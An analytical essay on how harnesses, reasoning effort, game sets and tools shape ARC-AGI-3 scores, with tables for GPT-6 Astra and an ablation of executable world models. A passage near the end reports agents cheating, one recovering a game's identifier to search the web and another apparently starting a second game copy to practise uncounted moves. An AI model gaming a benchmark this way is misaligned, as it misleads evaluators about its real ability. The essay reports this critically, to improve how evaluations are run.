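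Both settings are general. OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and neither contains information about ARC-AGI-3, so the result is good evidence that the score from the first harness understated what the model could do. The two scores don't show how much each setting contributed, since both changed together.

Five days earlier, ARC Prize had reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put that figure next to OpenAI's 38.3%, but the two are not comparable because the games, harnesses and reasoning effort all differed. OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games at the maximum setting, while ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on the 55 semi-private games and only at High. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was little time for testing.

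The choice of games alone could reverse the order of Sol and Opus 5. With the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol's 38.3% would become about 22%, well below Opus 5's score. That estimate is unreliable because the ratio varies between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, a ratio of 31%. Finding out whether Sol or Opus 5 was better would have required running both on the same games.

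### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

In September 2026 ARC Prize ran that kind of controlled comparison for two harnesses. It tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
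| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter works much like the settings that OpenAI had recommended in July, while the Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes.

The harness affected scores least at maximum effort. More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness, perhaps because a model needs more time when it has to reconstruct its understanding on every turn. Effort hardly mattered with the adapter, although a difference might not show up when scores are this close to 100%.

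Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as it did at low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason privately has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. At low effort, it may reason privately, and that reasoning is then lost. Each figure comes from one run, so this is only a guess, but a gap of almost 18 points over 55 games is unlikely to be pure luck.

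If "none" in the bottom row really means no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve at that setting. Most of the 61.5 points would then have to come from how it handles the rest of the conversation.

The adapter got its higher scores at a lower cost. Its most expensive run cost $23,457, less than the cheapest Standard run at $26,098. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

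Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. But the title goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with what seems to be much the same harness as the Standard one. Switching from Sol to Astra in that harness added 55 points, and switching from that harness to the adapter added another 37.

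Even this split depends on which change comes first. If Sol would have scored 38% with the adapter, changing the harness first would have added 30 points, and then changing the model would have added 62. There is no single correct split, because a better model also makes better use of what the harness preserves. OpenAI's July settings gave Sol only 38.3% on the public games, so a good harness alone was not enough.

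### From 0% to 97.1% on one game

The harnesses in the previous comparisons were general, but ARC Prize also tested more specialised ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

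The paper concludes that the picture format did not hold the model back, because the model could nearly master TR87 in the same format. That is convincing for TR87. The paper also concludes that specially built harnesses do well on games their designers have seen but not on unseen ones. These two games don't support that, because neither was among the three the researchers had worked with. If anything, the 97.1% is a success on an unseen game. The two results do show that a harness's effect can vary enormously from game to game, so nobody should judge a harness by its best result.

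In July 2026, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.07% and 24.7% on BP35 with various coding harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished every level.

Help is entirely game-specific when it contains the answers. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4% by learning from those manuals. Flash's score is little evidence about its ability to discover hidden rules, since GPT-5.6 had already discovered them.

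### Schema and AVO

Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with a harness called Schema, which has the model write its theory of the game as a program and check that program against the moves made so far. The same harness scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the announcement as quoted by Hacker News commenter westurner. Both scores are partly best-of-two, because games with weak results were run a second time and the better result counted, but that can't explain most of the gap between 38.3% and 95.35%.

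NVIDIA (2026) reported that AVO, an agent system running Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The company had built the core of AVO to speed up programs for its own chips, not for ARC-AGI-3. In one test on that original task, AVO worked for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a program. It keeps a permanent memory of earlier results, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent repeats itself without making progress. To connect AVO to the games, NVIDIA took much of the design from *VISTA*, which was made for ARC-AGI-3.

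In the post's subtitle, NVIDIA credits the complete system with raising Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but it rightly warns further down that the difference does not measure AVO's contribution. The 30% came from the semi-private games, with a different reasoning setting and set-up. To measure it fairly, NVIDIA would have had to run Opus 5 on the public games with a plain harness and the same reasoning setting as the complete system.

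*VISTA* also finished all 183 levels with Opus 5, taking 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported 99.95% with its own harness. When several different designs score near 100%, their scores can't show which design is better. All of them let a strong model keep records of its play outside its limited context, which may be most of what the model needed.

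Simple designs have also done well on hidden games. Tufa Labs was one of the winners of the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its agent wrote Python code and deleted its oldest messages. OpenAI criticised the official harness for deleting messages in the same way, but this may do less harm when the agent can store what it has learned in code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt performance.

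Entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* score between 5.2% and 100% on the public games. The 5.2% entry is a harness that ARC Prize adapted and gave memory and code execution. The table has no column for the model, so a reader can't tell whether the top entries have better harnesses or just newer models.

### An ablation of executable world models

An ablation removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (July 2026) applied this to a type of harness that had become popular for ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent maintains a program that simulates the game. It compared four versions:

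- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of the rules as it understands them.
- **Program:** it also has to maintain a working simulation of the game.
- **Simplified:** extra prompts tell it to replace special cases in the simulation with general rules.
- **Checked:** it also gets templates and a checking program that replays every recorded move in the simulation and compares the predicted picture with the real one, cell by cell.

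All four used Codex with access to files and Python, so the study compares kinds of coding agent and not coding agents with plain models. Each version played the 25 public games once at each setting. The average scores were:

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
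| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The best and worst versions in each row are 5 to 14 points apart. The average over the four versions rises by 38 points from the top row to the bottom row. Once the agent could write code, the choice of model and effort mattered more than the details of the harness.

Requiring a simulation did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agents that only had to keep a written description did better, perhaps because maintaining the program took effort away from the game. The checked version came first in every row, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version.

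The small differences in the table may be luck. Each game counts for four points of a 25-game average, and a single bad run can lose nearly all of them. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the checked version scored 4.8% on one game where the simplified version scored 100%. Without that failure, the checked version's lead in the bottom row would have been about 5 or 6 points instead of less than 2.

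The study then tested GPT-5.6 Sol in an updated harness. At maximum effort, the text version scored 96.0% and the checked version 98.8%. OpenAI had got 38.3% from the same model on the same games at the same effort. The requirement to build a simulation can't explain that gap, because the text version didn't have it. The most likely reason is that the agent could run code and keep files, but the two set-ups also differed in their prompts and in other ways. Testing the same agent without code would have settled the question.

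Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may include them. The harness hid the games' names to make them harder to recognise, but that can't rule out contamination.

Tools also give agents ways to cheat. Early versions of this harness exposed enough information for an agent to recover a game's real identifier and search the web. In another case, an agent apparently started a second copy of the game to practice moves that didn't count. The researcher blocked these methods and discarded the results, but a less careful tester might have reported them as better play.

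### The dispute between ARC Prize and OpenAI

ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how close models are to general intelligence. In its paper, it argues that a generally intelligent system should not need people to prepare it for each new task. The human testers had no strategy briefing or outside tools. With a specially designed harness, the score would reflect the designer's intelligence as well as the model's. Using the same harness for everyone also keeps the comparison between companies fair.

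The paper also argues that official test scores will reflect good ideas before long, even if the harness stays plain, because developers build the most general ideas into their models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique and became part of OpenAI's o1.

This is a strong argument against providing maps, hints and manuals, but a weaker one for discarding reasoning. The human testers all kept their thoughts from one move to the next, and a harness that erases a model's reasoning takes that ability away. The same harness also affected models unequally, because a model that writes its thoughts in its reply loses less than one that thinks privately.

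OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people actually use. The company trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products provide that access, so a score obtained without it reflects a set-up that few customers would choose. OpenAI adds that missing access to earlier reasoning also turned out to be the cause of low scores on another public benchmark.

OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, since its model had just done badly and the advice was to use its own newer interface. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is incomplete. Codex can run code, so testing the model as people use it there would mean letting it write programs, which produces scores near 96% instead of 38%. Testing a model as people use it is not a reason to include kept reasoning but leave out code. Provider-specific settings also make the test harder to inspect, because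 the tester can't read the reasoning that the provider stores.

ARC Prize at first defended its common set-up as the fair way to compare models. François Chollet then accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", and would accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

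That line is sensible. It allows retained reasoning and compaction but excludes Bedi's manuals. Systems like AVO are harder to classify because a general agent plays the games through an interface that someone designed for those games.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It says the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The adapter score is more useful for choosing a model for long tasks, while the Standard score is more useful for studying how well a model decides what to write down. Even the Standard score doesn't measure a model's ability separately from the harness, because a model can't play without one.

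### What to report with a score

Two scores are comparable only if a reader can check what differed between them. A report should state:

- **The model and its reasoning effort.** With the Standard harness, effort alone moved Astra's score by 45 points.
- **The games, with their version.** "ARC-AGI-3" could mean the public, semi-private or private set, and ARC Prize has revised some public games since launch.
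- **What the model sees.** This includes the prompt and whether the game arrives as an image, a grid of text or a list of objects.
- **What survives from turn to turn.** Private reasoning, visible notes and old moves need separate answers, along with what happens when the record gets too long.
- **Tools.** Access to code matters most, but web access could reveal solutions.
- **Help written for the games.** The report should say who or what wrote it and which games its author had seen.
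- **Limits and cost.** ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of the Astra runs above cost more than that. A cap that applied to some models and not others would affect the ranking.
- **The number of runs and how the tester chose among them.** An average of two attempts is a different measure from the better of two.
- **The scoring rule and its date.**

A comparison of models or harnesses should vary only the one being compared and keep everything else on this list the same. When companies need different settings, also publishing scores from a common harness lets readers see whether the ranking changes.

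Most of this fits in one line, such as this one for Astra's best-known result: "GPT-6 Astra, high effort, Provider Adapter harness with kept reasoning and compaction, no code or web access, 55 semi-private games, one run, September 2026, RHAE 99.9%, cost $18,817."
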